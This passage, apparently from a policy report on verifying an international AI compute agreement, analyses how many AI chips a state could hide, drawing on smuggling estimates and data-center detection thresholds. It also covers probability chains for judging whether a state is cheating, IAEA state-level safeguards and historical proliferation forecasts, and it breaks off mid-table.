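The number of chips made comes from the records of factories and of the companies that design and sell the chips. Located chips are those that inspectors have found or that owners have declared and can show. Lost chips are those that have broken or that their owners have scrapped. Subtracting the located and lost chips from the number made leaves a remainder that includes any hidden chips, along with many that nobody is hiding, such as those in small companies whose records the verifier hasn't checked.

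Every term has some error, and the subtraction makes the errors matter more. Take an invented account in which manufacturers have made 20 million H100-equivalents, give or take 2%. Inspectors have located 19.4 million, give or take 1%, and owners have scrapped 400,000, give or take 25%. The remainder is 200,000. The three errors are 400,000, 194,000 and 100,000 chips. If they are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

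√(400,000² + 194,000² + 100,000²) ≈ 456,000

The estimate is therefore 200,000 hidden chips, plus or minus 456,000. That range includes zero and extends to about 650,000, enough for 13 clusters like State A's. The range is so wide because subtracting one large count from another leaves a much smaller number without reducing the error. Both counts were accurate to within 2%, but State A's cluster would be only 0.25% of the world's stock, so they provide very little evidence about it.

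Errors of this size do occur. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), the research group found in April 2026 that, when counting Nvidia chips, it had failed to subtract some of Oracle's from a category called "Other". Although nobody was hiding anything, the mistake had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%, which is 20 times the size of State A's cluster.

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to show how much can currently be learned from public information. They give a total of 20.2 million "chips", but this figure matches Epoch AI's count in H100-equivalents, so the table uses that unit.

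| | H100-equivalents | Share of the total | Equal to how many State A clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made worldwide | 20.2 million | 100% | 404 |
| In facilities that Epoch AI has identified | about 3 million | 15% | 61 |
| Traced to the company that owns them | 15.7 million | 78% | 314 |
| Not traced to a named owner | 4.5 million | 22% | 90 |
| Left over after further tracing (rough guess) | about 1 million | 5% | 20 |

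About 1.1 million of the 4.5 million untraced chips are counted in China's total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the 4.5 million with more work, leaving a remainder "on the order of a million". They treat this remainder as a rough upper bound on the size of any hidden cluster. The bound is generous for State A, which would have to hold every chip in the world that remained untraced to reach it.

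The gap between the second and third rows matters because an inspector who knows that a company bought 100,000 chips may not know which buildings they are in, or whether they are all still there. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study that gathered public data on more than 500 large AI systems, estimated that it had captured only 10% to 20% of those that exist. That study and Epoch AI's project both relied on public sources, and Epoch AI's covered only large sites. Inspectors with access to sales records and the power to demand declarations should do far better. But if State A's own companies are helping it hide chips, the record is false even though the chips' owner is known.

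A count of one country's chips can tolerate a larger percentage error than a global count. China has roughly 2 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's estimates, so a cluster of 50,000 would be 2.5% of its stock, compared with 0.25% of the world's. This helps only if the verifier can also tell how many chips have crossed the border, including smuggled ones.

The number of chips a state could hide also depends on when the agreement starts. If 1% of the world's AI compute is unaccounted for, that is 200,000 H100-equivalents out of a stock of 20 million, but 2 million out of 200 million, the stock that the AI Futures Project's scenario assumes for the start of 2029. Unless record-keeping improves as fast as production grows, each year of delay lets a state hide more chips.

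### Chips bought before the agreement, and chips made at home

State A could have acquired its hidden chips before it signed, when buying them broke no agreement and nobody had to register them. Governments can see negotiations coming, so a state that plans to cheat can start setting chips aside early.

Hiding chips gets harder once the agreement begins. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data center, because so few factories make them, and could stop production at any factory they were unable to monitor. They judge this feasible today. If this works, the verifier has to search only for chips that existed before the agreement began, and the hidden stock can only shrink as chips wear out. The risk that State A has the chips for a hidden cluster would then arise mostly at the start of the agreement, not anew each year.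 Its leaders could still decide later to begin training on chips they had kept back.

A state with its own chip industry can also use domestic chips, but the supply is limited. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, China's Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while about a million Nvidia processors reached China legally. If a 910B does about a third of an H100's work, Huawei's output that year was equivalent to about 67,000 H100s. A government would have had to take three quarters of that output to fill State A's cluster, and the companies waiting for those chips would have noticed. Huawei was reportedly aiming to double its output, which would halve the share needed.

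The word "reportedly" reflects another weakness in the accounts. Foreign analysts know roughly how many chips Nvidia sells, because it publishes its revenue and its suppliers can confirm the volume. They have much less evidence about a manufacturer that answers mainly to its own government. If they underestimate its output by a fifth for several years, the uncounted chips are left out of the first line of the account, so nobody looks for them.

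Secret chip factories are a smaller worry for now. Koopmanschap and Barten think a covert plant for the most advanced AI chips is infeasible because of its size and complexity, and they expect that to remain true for some years.

### Estimates of smuggling into China

The best evidence on how many chips can move without the authorities' knowledge comes from smuggling that evades American export controls. Since October 2022 the United States has banned the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China without a licence. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled to China through 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This figure combines two estimates of the total, one based on chips leaving legal supply chains and the other on chips arriving on China's black market.

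Epoch AI added up the public allegations from 2024 and 2025 of AI chips being diverted to China and got about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nearly 90% of that. In one, American prosecutors charged employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting equipment to a front company that sent it on to China. The other comes from press reports about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. Most of the allegations remain unproven in court, and chips missing from a data center in Malaysia may have gone somewhere other than China.

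Epoch AI then corrected for false allegations and undiscovered smuggling, much as an analyst would correct a list of alleged treaty violations. If 80% of the alleged volume is real, which is Epoch's middle assumption, the result depends almost entirely on the share of smuggling that is discovered.

| Share of smuggling that came to light | Implied total |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 million |
| 25% | 900,000 |
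| 50% | 450,000 |
| 80% | 280,000 |

Epoch AI's central assumption is 25%, partly because investigators catch about that share of tax evasion and a third of corporate fraud. It concedes that the evidence can't settle whether the figure should be 10% or 80%, though a note to the same report gives the upper end as 60%. Its full model has a median of 530,000 for this half of the estimate, well below the table's 900,000, at least partly because the model allows for the possibility that the two big cases involved fewer chips than alleged.

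For the black market, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. Journalists' reports suggested that there were between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Epoch AI then raised the result somewhat to include buyers who don't use dealers. This half of the estimate has a median of 700,000, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

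Two rough methods that agree are more persuasive than one, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because some of the same chips probably appear in both. Other researchers' estimates add little independent support. The newsletter ChinaTalk based its estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents on an earlier one by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI modelled its dealer calculation on the same CNAS work. All three depend on the same few newspaper investigations, which CNAS (2025) summarised as pointing to tens or hundreds of thousands of chips in 2024.

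Customs records offer a separate check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference was all AI equipment, at the prices in the Supermicro case it would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents shipped through a single country. Trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, but a gap this large, in this product and on this route, is hard to explain without smuggling.

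Earlier estimates were much lower. In July 2025, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025), American officials thought that only about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips had reached China. People who knew the investigations doubted that any network could smuggle more than 100,000. Nine months later, Epoch AI put the number at 169,000 for 2024 alone, and even the low end of its interval for that year, 66,000, is more than double the officials' total. If Epoch AI is right, the US government missed most of these chips at the time, even though it had the strongest reason to count them. A verifier who adopts official estimates when an agreement begins could undercount in the same way.

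The buyers were mostly private companies, and selling the chips is legal inside China, so 660,000 is not the size of a hidden government stockpile. To fill its cluster, State A would need to gain control of about 8% of a flow that size without leaving the kind of evidence that led to the indictments.

### How much could a deliberate effort divert?

Unlike smugglers, who seek profit, State A would be trying to hide chips from inspectors. In a supplement to Plan A, the AI Futures Project estimated how much compute such an effort would obtain. It assumed that China starts a competent effort a year before the deal and that the US government carries out the plan's policies competently. Its 80% confidence interval was 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute, obtained without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

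What those percentages mean for State A depends on the size of the stock.

| Share diverted | With 20 million H100-equivalents in the world | With 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| 1.4% | 280,000 | 2.8 million |

With a stock like today's, the low end would fall short of State A's 50,000, and the high end would be more than five times that number. With the stock the scenario expects in 2029, even the low end is enough for four such clusters. The first column is less reliable because the estimate was made for the 2029 stock, and the share that a state can divert may change as production grows.

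The estimate also depends heavily on its conditions. A careless American government would miss more, and a Chinese effort that began three years ahead could presumably collect more than one that began a year ahead. "Unambiguous" is also a strict standard, because a state might obtain 1% of the world's chips while leaving a lot of suggestive evidence. The median estimate for the covert project was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for the chance of detection, which is three times what the secret project has in the scenario's story. The AI Futures Project says that its team had differing intuitions about covert projects and that further work could improve the analysis considerably.

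According to Astral Codex Ten's summary of the same analysis, the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The essay describes the remaining 1.5% first as a share of all existing chips and later as a share of China's. If the world had 200 million H100-equivalents and China had 8% of them, the remainder would be 3 million on the first reading and 240,000 on the second. The supplement's upper limit of 1.4% of the world's computing fits the first reading.

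Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute is about 3% of the world's stock, more than twice the top of Plan A's range of 0.1% to 1.4%. Both estimates can be right. The smuggling took place over several years of uneven enforcement, and investigators learned of some of it, so much of that 3% would not count as hidden in Plan A's sense. Still, relying on Plan A's range requires confidence that enforcement will be much better than it was in 2024 and 2025.

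### A late discovery in Shanghai

In November 2026 journalists found restricted chips in a Shanghai data center where no official had reported them. Bloomberg's investigation, carried in The Straits Times as *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, describes how two Chinese companies had installed equipment there with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Exporters have never been allowed to send these chips to China without an American licence. The site has ties to Megaspeed and to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed employee according to Tom's Hardware's *Banned Nvidia Blackwell AI racks surface in China*.

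The evidence came from loan paperwork. One company had pledged a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra chips as security for a 96 million yuan loan, and the filing included the rack's serial number, which the reporters looked up in a public warranty database. The other had described a Blackwell server in documents for a loan in late 2025, about a year before that machine became public knowledge. How the rack reached China is still unclear.

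The documents establish little. If a Blackwell Ultra chip counts as about two and a half H100s, the ratio Epoch AI's figures imply for the similar B200, one rack is worth 180 H100-equivalents, and State A would need about 280 racks. Local media said the site was designed for up to 800,000 servers, but nobody outside knows what it holds. The companies also did little to keep their hardware secret, since they told their lenders what they had and where it was.

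A state program would not mortgage its chips, so this kind of paperwork might never exist for State A, but a verifier under an agreement would have far more than public filings. The case is most useful as a measure of delay. If a machine were discovered a year after it arrived, half the time available in a two-year agreement would be gone, even if its owners had hardly hidden it.

### How large a site could stay hidden?

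Searching for buildings does not depend on counting chips, but how well it works depends on the size of the facility. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute the threshold of about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, to cooling, because a facility above that size needs large cooling towers or water-cooled plant, which is unusual on a building with such a small floor area. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings over 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A facility a tenth of the threshold size uses the same cooling equipment as many ordinary commercial buildings, and 100 H100-equivalents fit inside a shipping container.

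A lower power threshold also means more places to check. One estimate puts the number of data centers above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, few enough for an inspectorate to check one by one. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, and many other businesses draw that much power.

All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a state using active concealment could hide 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, and State A's 50,000 falls in the middle of that range. They add that concealing a site at the top of the range would be difficult, and that researchers have barely studied how well concealment works. The probability of detection is therefore below 100% by an unknown amount, and an analyst would have no basis for turning that into a 50% chance of successful concealment.

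Better chips will shift this range. The 10 MW threshold is based on electricity use and heat, and 10 MW supports 10,000 H100-equivalents only when the chips are H100s. If the trend described earlier holds, chips four years newer would let State A run its whole cluster on 10 MW. Today's search methods would then find clusters of 50,000 H100-equivalents about as often as they now find clusters of 10,000.

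The threshold for a single site also matters less if a program can use several. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that developers could train large models across many small sites, though less efficiently as the scale grows. The total number of missing chips would then limit the program's size, rather than the largest site that could escape a search. Baker and colleagues point out that whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could still expose a program spread over small clusters, because neither depends on spotting a building. In the case of State A, whose 50,000 chips count as one cluster wherever they are, good chip accounts are more useful than good satellite images if its engineers can accept the loss of efficiency.

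### What a limit on size can rule out

Suppose the verifier's accounts of State A's compute become good enough to show that at most 20,000 H100-equivalents are missing from them. An analyst can then practically rule out a hidden cluster of 50,000 without having to guess how badly State A's leaders want one. Few other kinds of evidence are this decisive, which is a good reason to spend money on the accounts before an agreement begins.

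With 20,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, State A would need about four years to exceed the loosest proposed limit on training compute for a single run, but only about a day and a half to exceed the strictest.

A large gap in the accounts, by contrast, is poor evidence that State A is cheating. Honest states have gaps too, because of bad records, smuggling by private companies and unreported chip failures. If 95% of states with a hidden program would show a gap of at least 50,000 chips, and so would 90% of states without one, finding such a gap raises the probability that State A has a hidden program only from 10% to 10.5%. The gap does mean that a program of that size is possible, but an analyst who has already counted it as opportunity shouldn't count it again as a sign of guilt.

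## How do motive, capability and opportunity become one probability?

State A has a hidden program only if its leaders want one, can get the chips, power and people for it, can keep those out of the verifier's accounts, and then decide to go ahead. An analyst can estimate a probability for each of these and multiply them:

prior = P(motive) × P(capability given motive) × P(opportunity given both) × P(decision given all three)

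Each probability after the first assumes that everything before it is true. The second, for example, is the chance that State A would have 50,000 H100-equivalents to spare if its leaders wanted a hidden program.

Motive and opportunity need narrow definitions so that no factor is counted twice. Motive means that the leaders see a gain large enough to consider cheating seriously. Their fear of the penalty is counted in the decision to cheat. Opportunity means that State A can set the chips aside without the verifier's records showing it. The detection probability covers whether a search would then find the site.

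The inputs below are illustrative. The last column shows how the prior changes when one input moves between its low and high values and the other three stay at their middle values.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Prior if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | 20% | 40% | 70% | 4.8% to 16.8% |
| Capability, given motive | 60% | 80% | 95% | 7.2% to 11.4% |
| Opportunity, given both | 30% | 60% | 90% | 4.8% to 14.4% |
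| Decision, given all three | 15% | 50% | 80% | 2.9% to 15.4% |
| **Product of all four** | **0.5%** | **9.6%** | **47.9%** | |

The decision to go ahead contributes most to the spread in the probability, with motive close behind. Capability contributes little, because a state with access to chips that wanted 50,000 H100-equivalents could probably get them. The decision and the motive are also the only inputs that inspectors can't measure.

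Good chip accounts still help, because evidence that pushes opportunity almost to zero brings the whole product down with it.

### Checking the chain against the record

The middle estimate of 9.6% is close to the 12.3% from an equal mixture of past treaties, but the inputs are invented, so the similarity doesn't confirm the estimate. The harder case is when an analyst's chain gives 40% or 50% and the treaty record gives 12%.

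An analyst can reconcile the base rate with the chain of probabilities by writing the base rate as a chain too. Suppose a typical past signatory had a 40% chance of having a motive and, given the earlier steps, an 80% chance of having the capability, a 70% chance of having the opportunity and a 55% chance of deciding to go ahead. Multiplying these gives a base rate of 12.3%. The analyst then changes only the inputs for which there is evidence that State A differs from past signatories. If its leaders seem 1.5 times as likely to want what the agreement forbids, motive rises from 40% to 60% and the prior rises from 12.3% to 18.5%.

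Nobody has measured the four inputs for past signatories, and many other sets would multiply to 12.3%. The result depends only on the ratio between State A's input and the typical one, so the choice of set matters little unless a change would push an input above 100%. An analyst defending the high estimate of 47.9% has to show that State A is nearly four times as likely to cheat as the average state in the record, and has to say which inputs account for the difference.

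### Linked factors

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one is conditional on the earlier ones. Suppose that 20% of states like State A want a hidden program and that 30% have the chips for one. Treating these as independent gives 6% with both. But a state that wants a program buys chips and trains engineers. If 80% of the states with a motive have the chips, the correct figure is 16%, nearly three times as high. The overall share with chips is still 30% if 17.5% of the states without a motive have them.

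Some links between the factors lower the combined probability instead. A government that everyone suspects of wanting a program will attract more attention from foreign intelligence services, so it may have less opportunity than average to run one in secret.

The analyst's errors in estimating the four inputs can also be linked. Suppose the low, middle and high values in the table are equally likely for each input. If the errors are independent, the average prior is 9.8%. But a single misjudgement, such as underrating how much State A's leaders fear a rival, could make several inputs too low at once. In the extreme case, where the inputs are all low, all middle or all high, the average is 19.3%. So an analyst who is unsure about all four inputs for the same reason should hold a prior well above the product of the middle values.

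### Too many steps

Adding steps to the chain tends to make any program seem improbable, even though the analysis looks more thorough. An analyst might split State A's project into ten steps, including the money, site, power supply, cooling, engineers and cover story, and give each an 80% chance. The product is 10.7%. If the analyst splits the same project into twenty steps and gives each 80%, the product is 1.2%, although nothing about State A has changed.

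The mistake is giving the later steps a probability of only 80%. A government that has approved a secret program, paid for it and obtained the chips will not give up one time in five because of cooling problems. If the first step has a probability of 80% and each of the other nine has a probability of 97%, the product is 61%.

The Soviet biological weapons program is a useful test of multiplying probabilities. The program existed, but someone in the 1970s who multiplied separate chances for its staffing, civilian cover and secrecy would have got a tiny probability that it did.

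Long chains also tend to cover only one route. State A could buy its chips before the agreement, smuggle them, take them from domestic factories or rent them abroad. If each route had a 25% chance of working and they were independent, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.75^4, or 68%. Four inputs are probably about right for State A, with one of them covering all the routes to the chips.

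### Evidence used twice

Suppose newspapers report that smugglers are bringing large numbers of chips into State A, and the analyst thinks such reports are three times as likely if there is a hidden program as if there is not. A prior of 10% then rises to 25%. Later, inspectors search the country and include the same newspaper reports in their file. If the analyst treats the file as new evidence and multiplies the odds by three again, the probability reaches 50%.

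The error from counting evidence twice remains after a search finds nothing. If the search had a 90% chance of detecting a program (d = 90%), finding nothing lowers the correct prior of 25% to 3.2% but the double-counted prior of 50% to 9.1%, which is nearly three times as high. Several agencies can make this mistake together without noticing. A government that heard from three analysts, each relying on a different estimate of smuggling into China, might think it had three independent confirmations, although the estimates share many of their sources.

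Double counting can also reassure people too much. An analyst may set State A's opportunity at 10% instead of 60% because inspectors would surely find the cluster, which lowers the prior to 1.6%. If inspectors then search with d = 90% and find nothing, the probability falls to 0.16%. But this counts the inspectors' skill twice, in the prior and again in the search. The correct result, starting from 9.6%, is about 1.1%.

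The remedy is dull. The analyst keeps a list of every piece of evidence, with the one place in the calculation where it goes.

### Better inspection lowers the prior too

The chain so far uses a fixed probability for State A's decision, but leaders who expect to get caught are less likely to go ahead. The quality of the inspections therefore affects the prior before any search begins.

The next table keeps motive, capability and opportunity at their middle values. Only the decision changes with the chance of detection that State A's leaders expect. The table uses an invented relationship between the two and treats the leaders' expectation as correct.

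| Chance of detection | Chance that the leaders go ahead | Prior | After a null search | After a null search, if the prior had stayed at 9.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 15.4% | 12.7% | 7.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 9.6% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 90% | 15% | 2.9% | 0.3% | 1.1% |

Raising the chance of detection from 20% to 90% cuts the final probability by a factor of about seven if the prior is fixed, and by a factor of more than 40 if the leaders respond to the higher chance of detection.

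Detection ability lowers the prior only if State A knows about it. Suppose the verifier has a secret method that raises d to 90% while State A's leaders still expect 20%. The prior stays at 15.4%, and a null search brings it to 1.8%, six times as high as if the leaders had known about the method. The verifier would catch more programs in that case because more would exist. An inspectorate that wants few programs should advertise what it can do, except for details that would help a state evade it. The effect also depends on timing, since inspectors can't deter State A from hiding chips that it hid before they arrived.

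In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) describe the same response among states that might want nuclear weapons. They use the political scientist Vipin Narang's distinction between hedging (building up skills under cover of a legal program), hiding, and sprinting openly for the bomb. A hedging state may start hiding if detection weakens, and a hiding state that fears exposure may start to sprint. Their model subtracts the world's ability to detect programs from a state's ability to evade detection. The starting values, 50 and 20, are assumed, so the model illustrates the argument but doesn't test it.

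If they are right, the prior falls partly because leaders switch to other strategies. Leaders of State A who drop the idea of a secret cluster may instead hoard as many chips as the rules allow, or leave the agreement and train openly, and the prior for a clandestine program covers neither. Allison and Herzog also warn that deterrence may erode once somebody has successfully challenged it. In the chain, if a hidden program were discovered years late, every other government would lower its estimate of d, which would raise the prior for all of them.

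Deterrence can also be counted twice. Both sides of the START treaty expected inspections to work, so the treaty's compliance record already reflects deterrence. An analyst who starts from that record and then lowers the probability for deterrence is counting it again, unless inspections under the AI agreement would be better than START's.

### How the nuclear inspectorate does it

The nearest working precedent is the IAEA, which has been turning judgements about whole countries into inspection plans since the 1990s. From the late 1980s, its inspectors followed criteria that set how often and how thoroughly to check each type of nuclear plant. These criteria did not help them find undeclared plants, like Iraq's. The agency therefore began to look at each state as a whole, an approach it has called the state-level concept since 2004.

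The core of the method is acquisition path analysis, in which analysts list, step by step, the technically plausible ways a particular state could obtain material for a bomb. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) gives an example for a state that has declared a uranium conversion plant and a research reactor. The state could take uranium from the plant, make it into targets at a secret workshop, irradiate the targets in the reactor, and extract the plutonium at a second secret site. The agency then aims to detect each of the four steps.

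*Formalizing Acquisition Path Analysis for the IAEA’s State-Level Concept* proposes a more mathematical version of this analysis. Analysts would model the state's capabilities as a network, rank the paths through it, and then make a strategic assessment.

In its own version of path analysis, the IAEA assesses what a state could do if it tried, without judging whether the state intends to follow any of the paths. It estimates capability and part of opportunity in the chain, but declines to estimate motive or the decision.

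The agency also adjusts its plans to six "state-specific factors", a list it calls exhaustive. The table gives the agency's examples and, in the last column, what an AI inspectorate might use instead.

| Factor | Example | Possible counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Type of agreement, and the agency's latest conclusion | Whether an Additional Protocol is in force | Which inspections the state has accepted |
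| Nuclear industry and technical capability | Ability to enrich uranium | Chip stock, chip factories, large data centers |
| Quality of the national accounts | Whether the national authority has its own measuring equipment | A national register of chips |
| Measures that inspectors can use there | Remote monitoring | Monitoring devices in data centers |
| Cooperation | Prompt reports, visas and access for inspectors | The same |
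| Past experience | Unresolved anomalies, power cuts that stop equipment | The same, after some years |

The list has no place for a state's alliances, its form of government or what its president has said about nuclear weapons.

Each year the IAEA draws a conclusion about nearly every state where it applies safeguards. The strongest, called the broader conclusion, is that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful use. It is open only to states with both full safeguards and an Additional Protocol, and it requires that inspectors found no sign of diverted declared material or of undeclared material or activities. If the agency is still evaluating whether there are undeclared activities, it concludes only that the declared material remained in peaceful use. The IAEA reports that for 2024, 75 of 137 eligible states received the broader conclusion and 61 received only the narrower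 one. In 2026 the European Union's diplomatic service counted 75 states with the broader conclusion and 63 still under evaluation. The backlog has not shrunk since 2021, when it was 60.

The broader conclusion serves as a posterior, but the IAEA attaches no probability to it and could hardly calculate one. At declared plants, inspectors plan for a detection probability of 90%, 50% or 20%, depending on the material and the purpose of the inspection. For undeclared activities, the agency sets its level of effort only "in more general terms". State A's cluster would be a hidden site, and without a detection probability d for such sites, nobody can say how far a year without findings should lower the odds.

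This year's conclusion is also one of next year's state-specific factors, since a state with the broader conclusion can qualify for lighter inspections. Using last year's posterior as this year's prior is correct in principle, but lighter inspections make the next null result weaker evidence. If d at some plant drops from 90% to 50%, finding nothing there reduces the odds to half their previous value instead of a tenth.

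### Russia's objection

Discussion of the concept became tense in 2012 and peaked over the next two years, according to *Lexical History of the State level Concept* (2021), a study by the Vienna research centre VCDNP. Foreign Policy Blogs (2012) reported that Russia, Argentina and Brazil disagreed with the agency. Russia had supported the changes, but at the agency's board meeting that June it began calling the approach discriminatory. The analyst Mark Hibbs thought this change might be part of a tougher line towards the West.

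The agency's members asked for an explanation and in 2013 received a short one, *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level*. After it raised more questions, officials held six technical meetings with member states in the first seven months of 2014 and published the much longer supplementary document that August.

*Statement by Russian Representative to the IAEA Grigory Berdennikov* (2014) objects that, under the new concept, the agency's staff would set the frequency and intensity of inspections for each state as a whole rather than for each type of plant. They would base these decisions on state-specific factors and any relevant information, including what third parties supplied. A third party may be another government's intelligence service, so a state with hostile and well-informed rivals could face more inspections than an identical state without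 them.

Other governments had more practical worries. The Carnegie Endowment (2014), an American research institute, reported that some had lost track of the agency's changing names for its reforms. They also asked whether the agency could collect and check so much data, and whether its long investigation of Iran was a trial run for methods it would later use on every country.

In reply, the IAEA argued that the six factors were technical facts with no political content, and that it had used such factors under various names since 1978. It said that the concept gave it no new rights, that nearly all its information came from the states themselves and its own inspectors, and that its staff checked third-party information before acting on it. A team evaluates each state, using set procedures to limit individual bias, and several levels of management review the result. The agency promised to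 use the same process for all states with the same type of agreement.

This answers the charge about the factors fairly well. An analyst can count a state's reactors without judging its government's character. Cooperation is a more doubtful factor, because a state may delay visas or restrict access to protect secrets unrelated to nuclear weapons. The reply is weakest on intelligence from other governments. Checking can catch a false report, but it can't correct for the lack of reports about states with friendlier neighbours, so even a set of true reports can be biased.

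The promise of equal treatment also covers less than it seems to. The five recognised nuclear powers, including Russia, have voluntary agreements under which the agency inspects only selected plants, so the method Russia was objecting to would barely affect its own industry.

### Where the practice stands now

The agency has since tried to remove judgement from the method by standardising it. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), it began a project in 2019 to make path analysis more consistent, and finished the new procedure in 2024. Estimates of how long a state would need to complete a path had been especially subjective. Experts from the European Commission and thirteen countries, including Russia and Brazil, helped define a model secret plant, with standard times for processing enough material for a bomb.

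Analysts now sort paths into near term (two years or less), medium term and long term (five years or more). Short paths and those that involve the most sensitive material get higher detection goals and more inspection. The goals depend on a state's technology, its agreement and the IAEA's latest conclusion, so the agency claims to "differentiate between States without discrimination".

By mid-2025 the agency had applied the refined method to 45 states. Almost all could expect the same number of inspections as before or fewer, and a few could expect slightly more. But all 45 already had the broader conclusion, so the method has so far covered the least contentious states. The agency is still adapting it for states that lack the broader conclusion or an Additional Protocol.

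Russia has not changed its position. In 2025 its mission to the UN was still waiting for a full report on the concept. In 2026 its delegate Kondratenkov told the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference that state-level approaches remain "merely an experiment" until the agency's board has decided on such a report (*Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov*). He wanted the agency to respect the presumption of innocence and to rely only on information that its staff would defend in open debate. The PIR Center, a Russian institute, also wants the agency to specify the factors more closely and adopt Russia's proposals on transparency about the information it obtains.

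A presumption of innocence is compatible with a prior above zero, because it is a rule about what the agency may conclude and do. Police can patrol one street more than another while presuming everyone on both is innocent. Meeting the demand for open debate would do more harm, because governments share intelligence on the understanding that it stays secret, and some would stop sharing it.

### One prior for all states, or one for each?

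An AI inspectorate would face the same choice, and it can quantify both options. For example, it might have ten member states, nine with a 2% chance of a hidden program and one with a 20% chance, and want a search that finds nothing to lower the probability for every state to 1%.

If inspectors give all ten states the average prior of 3.8%, they need a detection probability of about 74% in every state. If they fit the prior to each state, they need about 50% for the nine and 96% for the tenth. Under either plan, they miss an average of about 0.097 programs, or roughly one for every ten agreements like this one. But the fitted plan requires 30% fewer examinations if inspectors examine chips at random, because the number of examinations is then proportional to −ln(1 − d), where d is the detection probability.

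Using a single prior for every state also misleads whoever reads the result. If a search with a 74% chance of detecting a program found nothing, the inspectorate would report a 1% chance of a program in every state, when the true figure for the tenth is 6%. Governments would know that the tenth state was different and would use their own numbers instead.

One argument for giving every state the same prior is that the inspectorate may suspect the wrong one. Suppose the state it suspects really has a 2% probability of running a program, and one of the nine it trusts has a 20% probability. The fitted plan then misses 0.179 programs on average, 84% more than the plan that treats all states alike. Biased priors therefore do worse here than a single crude one, and a state that meant to cheat would try to look trustworthy. The fitted plan also weakens deterrence, because the nine trusted states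 would learn that their chance of getting caught had dropped from 74% to 50%.

Politics may prevent inspectors from officially assigning different probabilities of cheating to different countries. A large country is unlikely to join an agreement whose inspectors officially rate it ten times as likely to cheat as its neighbours. In the nuclear system, the strongest states are mostly exempt from inspection, so they could argue about fairness on behalf of others. Under an AI agreement, the United States and China would be the main countries inspected, and each would object on its own behalf.

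The IAEA's practice suggests a compromise, which is to base the prior on what a state could do and leave out what it wants. An AI inspectorate would list the paths to a hidden cluster, such as stockpiling chips before the agreement, diverting them from declared data centers or renting abroad, and inspect the easiest ones most. It could not group paths by time as the agency does, though. State A could pass the strictest proposed ceiling within 14 hours of having the chips, so nearly every path would count as near term. It would be better to rank paths by the size of the cluster they allow.

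An AI agreement would need to treat cooperation carefully, because it causes trouble in the nuclear system. Baker and colleagues mention that the agreement could define refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation. Inspectors could then report the refusal as a fact, without having to say what they think the state is hiding.

For State A, the inspectorate would publish the chance that it could assemble and conceal the cluster if it tried. With the middle inputs, this is 80% × 60%, or 48%. Each government would supply its own estimates for motive and decision. A government that puts State A's motive at 40% and its decision at 50% gets a prior of 9.6%, while one that puts them at 70% and 80% gets 26.9%.

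This would waste effort, because a country with a large chip industry and no wish to cheat would get as many inspections as an equally capable country that feared its rivals. It would also leave the most uncertain inputs to the governments with the strongest feelings about State A, though those governments would at least work from the same account of its chips.

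## How well have experts judged hidden weapons programs?

Governments that supply their own estimates of State A's motive and decision will get them from intelligence analysts and outside specialists, because statistical models of proliferation are too weak to replace expert judgement. Analysts have made similar estimates about nuclear weapons since the 1940s, and governments have released enough of these for historians to check how often the analysts were right.

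### American forecasts of who wanted the bomb

In *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, Miller (2022) examined nearly 200 US assessments of whether foreign countries wanted nuclear weapons. The assessments come from National Intelligence Estimates written between 1957 and 1966, which gave the joint view of the US intelligence agencies and usually covered the next ten years. Miller counted a forecast as correct if it gave an event more than a 50% chance and the event happened within the forecast period, or if it gave the event less than a 50% chance and the event did not happen.

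By that test, close to 80% of the forecasts were correct, but the early ones were much less accurate. Analysts got 39% right in 1957 and 56% in 1958, then 92% in 1960 and more than 80% in both 1961 and 1963. In the early estimates, they repeatedly predicted that Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany would seek the bomb. They mostly dropped that prediction in the later ones.

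The percentages in Miller's *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* imply the following counts.

| Forecast and outcome | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts expected a country to seek the bomb, and it did | 14 | 43 |
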